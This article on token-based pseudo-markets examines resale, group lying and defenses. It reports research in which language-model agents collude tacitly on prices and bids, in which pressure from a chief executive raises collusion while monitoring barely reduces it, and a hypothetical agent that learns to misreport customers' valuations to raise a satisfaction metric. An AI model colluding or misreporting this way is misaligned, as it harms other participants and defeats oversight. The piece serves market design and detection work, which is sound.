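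Resale is easiest to justify for things people use to earn money, such as a fishing permit or computing time for a business, because their value to the holder is mostly financial. It is hardest to justify for a basic allowance that everyone is supposed to have, such as the computing time Ana needs to contest an eviction. Places in university courses are closer to a basic allowance, because a cash resale price would attract students with no interest in the course.

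A compromise is to allow resale only for tokens, as Wharton's old course auction did with points and Feeding America does with shares. Prendergast explains that Feeding America avoided real money because it feared that food banks' budgets would depend on their fund-raising skills. Resale for tokens helps people whose plans have changed, but it also lets people disguise a sale of tokens. Ana could list something worthless, Ben could buy it for 100 tokens, and she could pay him in cash. Feeding America doesn't allow negative prices on food that food banks resell, which stops sellers from passing shares to buyers, but buyers can still pass shares to sellers by overpaying.

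### Lies that work only in groups

A group may be able to manipulate a market easily even if one person lying alone cannot. In the earlier market for goods x and y, everyone had 1 token, 50 people valued a unit of either good at 0.5, and another 50 wanted only x.

If all 50 people who value both goods claim to value x at 0.9 and y at 0.1, y costs only 0.2 tokens, and each of them gains as much as Ana did by telling the same lie in the two-person market. Each person who wants only x gets 5/9 of a unit instead of a whole one. The table shows the most that groups of different sizes can gain by lying.

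| How many of the 50 lie together | Largest gain for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 25 | 8.6% |
| 50 | Almost 50% |

A larger market doesn't help if the group grows with it, because the protection that size gives depends on independent reports.

If people reported separately, the full group would probably not keep to the lie, because a member who secretly told the truth would get five units of y at 0.2 tokens each, for a total value of 2.5. But if one company's software writes all 50 reports, no member can switch to the truth alone. The company might not intend to cheat. If it trained its agent to raise its customers' average satisfaction, the agent could learn this lie because it raises that average.

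### Agents that share a model

Agents from different companies can also act alike if they use the same underlying model. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and a group of people tasks such as naming a city. When players earned a reward for matching each other, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When players earned a reward for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

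With live bidding, agents that all make the same choice could do as much harm as agents that collude. If a thousand people would be equally happy with a morning or an afternoon slot, and their agents all choose the morning, the agents needlessly drive up its price. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of a model tend to duplicate each other's choices when they would do better to choose differently. A central solver avoids this duplication if the agents report that both slots are equally good.

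Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, looked for the same effect in sealed-bid auctions. They created 60 agents by giving 20 models three different prompts each, and had them bid in 200 rounds at each of several randomness settings. After controlling for the items' features, they found a correlation of 0.053 between the bids of agents with the same model, compared with 0.0001 for agents with different models. The effect was small and weakened when the models' answers were more random.

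Stronger correlation between bids can matter even if each agent's bids look normal. If two bids are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the higher one averages 2/3 when they are independent and 1/2 when they are always identical. In a token market, bidders who spent less would have more left for later auctions. Xu and colleagues prove that testing one bidder's history can't detect this coordination, because each bidder's own bids follow the same pattern as an honest bidder's.

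Comparing bidders with each other is better but can produce false alarms. In 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, many pairs of bidders were already highly correlated. To keep false alarms to 5%, a test would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81. At such levels, a group of five could take roughly 5% to 11% of the seller's revenue. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting a market's independent decision-makers. In the Ethereum data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

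### Experiments on collusion

Several experiments have found that language-model agents keep prices favorable to themselves without instructions to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents bid against each other 300 times for an item worth the same to both. Competition should have pushed their bids up to that value. Each agent's average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when the instructions mentioned that higher bids win more often.

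Those auctions took place in March 2024, but newer models behave similarly when they act as sellers. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents set prices for competing products. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether monitoring reduces collusion. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds, and the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, the sellers' instructions warned that they would lose their licenses for colluding, or included a message from the chief executive threatening to shut them down if their profit margins were too low.

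| Condition | Average price |
|---|---|
| Sellers can't send each other messages | $87.71 |
| Sellers can send messages | $90.52 |
| Messages and monitoring | $86.24 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, monitoring and pressure | $96.16 |

Messages made sellers coordinate more, but the price difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. The effect of pressure is much clearer, and monitoring barely reduced it. An operator should therefore test agents under the demanding instructions that people are likely to give them.

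Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four sellers set prices for 200 rounds, using the cheapest models from four companies. When all the sellers were Claude agents, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. The figure was 72% for Gemini, 24% for DeepSeek and nothing for GPT, whose agents set prices even higher than a monopoly would. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model, although the market with all four models was significantly less collusive. The agents that led prices up earned less than those that followed, so punishing whoever profits most could miss the instigator.

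Differences in patience and access to data can weaken collusion between AI agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient sellers raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one seller cared only about the short term, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's prices. It was 36% with three patient sellers and 3% with five.

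Agents don't always collude. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found that agents choosing how much to produce consistently reached competitive outcomes. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two bidders lowered their bids together, but their prompt had told them to try. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that agents should be certified before they make market decisions, but acknowledges the objection that small, closed experiments may themselves encourage collusion.

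These results apply only partly to pseudo-markets. Sellers who raise prices together take money from buyers, and bidders who agree to bid low take it from the seller. But in a token market, if every agent halves its bids, prices halve and everyone gets the same goods. The risk is that some agents collude to gain at the expense of other participants, and none of these experiments tested that with equal token budgets.

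### Defenses and their costs

| Defense | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that people can't transfer | Selling tokens | People who want none of the goods get nothing from their budget |
| Allocations tied to a named person | Reselling what they buy | People can't pass on a booking when their plans change |
| Use it or return it | Hoarding items to resell | Some items come back too late for anyone to use |
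| Sealed reports | Checking that other members of a group kept their promises | Participants have to rely on an auditor |
| Random checks | Buying on someone else's behalf | Staff time and privacy |
| Limits on each provider's share of budgets | Moving prices through many customers' reports | Some people can't use the agent they prefer |
| Permitted joint bids | Pooling in secret | Groups can outbid individuals openly |

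The first two defenses work best together, but Ben could still win the machine in his own name and run Ana's jobs on it. The operator should therefore check at random whose jobs are running on the machine. When someone returns an item early, the operator can refund most of the tokens and offer the item to others. A full refund would encourage people to book things just in case.

Joint bids make sense when the bidders will actually share the item, as small food banks do with a truckload. The operator can require each joint bid to list its members. If people could take turns using a machine, selling shares of time on it works better, because pooling tokens then brings no advantage.

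Limiting how many people one company can represent can be very effective against joint misreporting. In the example with goods x and y, the largest gain falls from almost 50% to 2.8% if a company can represent only ten of the 50 people. Companies that share a reporting system have to be counted as one. The limit is less effective against agents that learn to coordinate through prices, as Lee's mixed markets show.

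The operator can also compare agents' reports with choices that people make directly. An agent that exaggerates the value of an item for one customer may just be a bad agent. But if the reports for hundreds of one company's customers are wrong in the same direction, and the error lowers the price of something those customers want, the company should have to explain it.

Rules against collusion need penalties. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of companies that could divide markets between them. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% when software enforced a public list of penalties. A written ban in the agents' instructions had no reliable effect, although Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. A pseudo-market operator could suspend people for selling tokens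 or handing over goods in secret, but it shouldn't punish them for similar bids alone.
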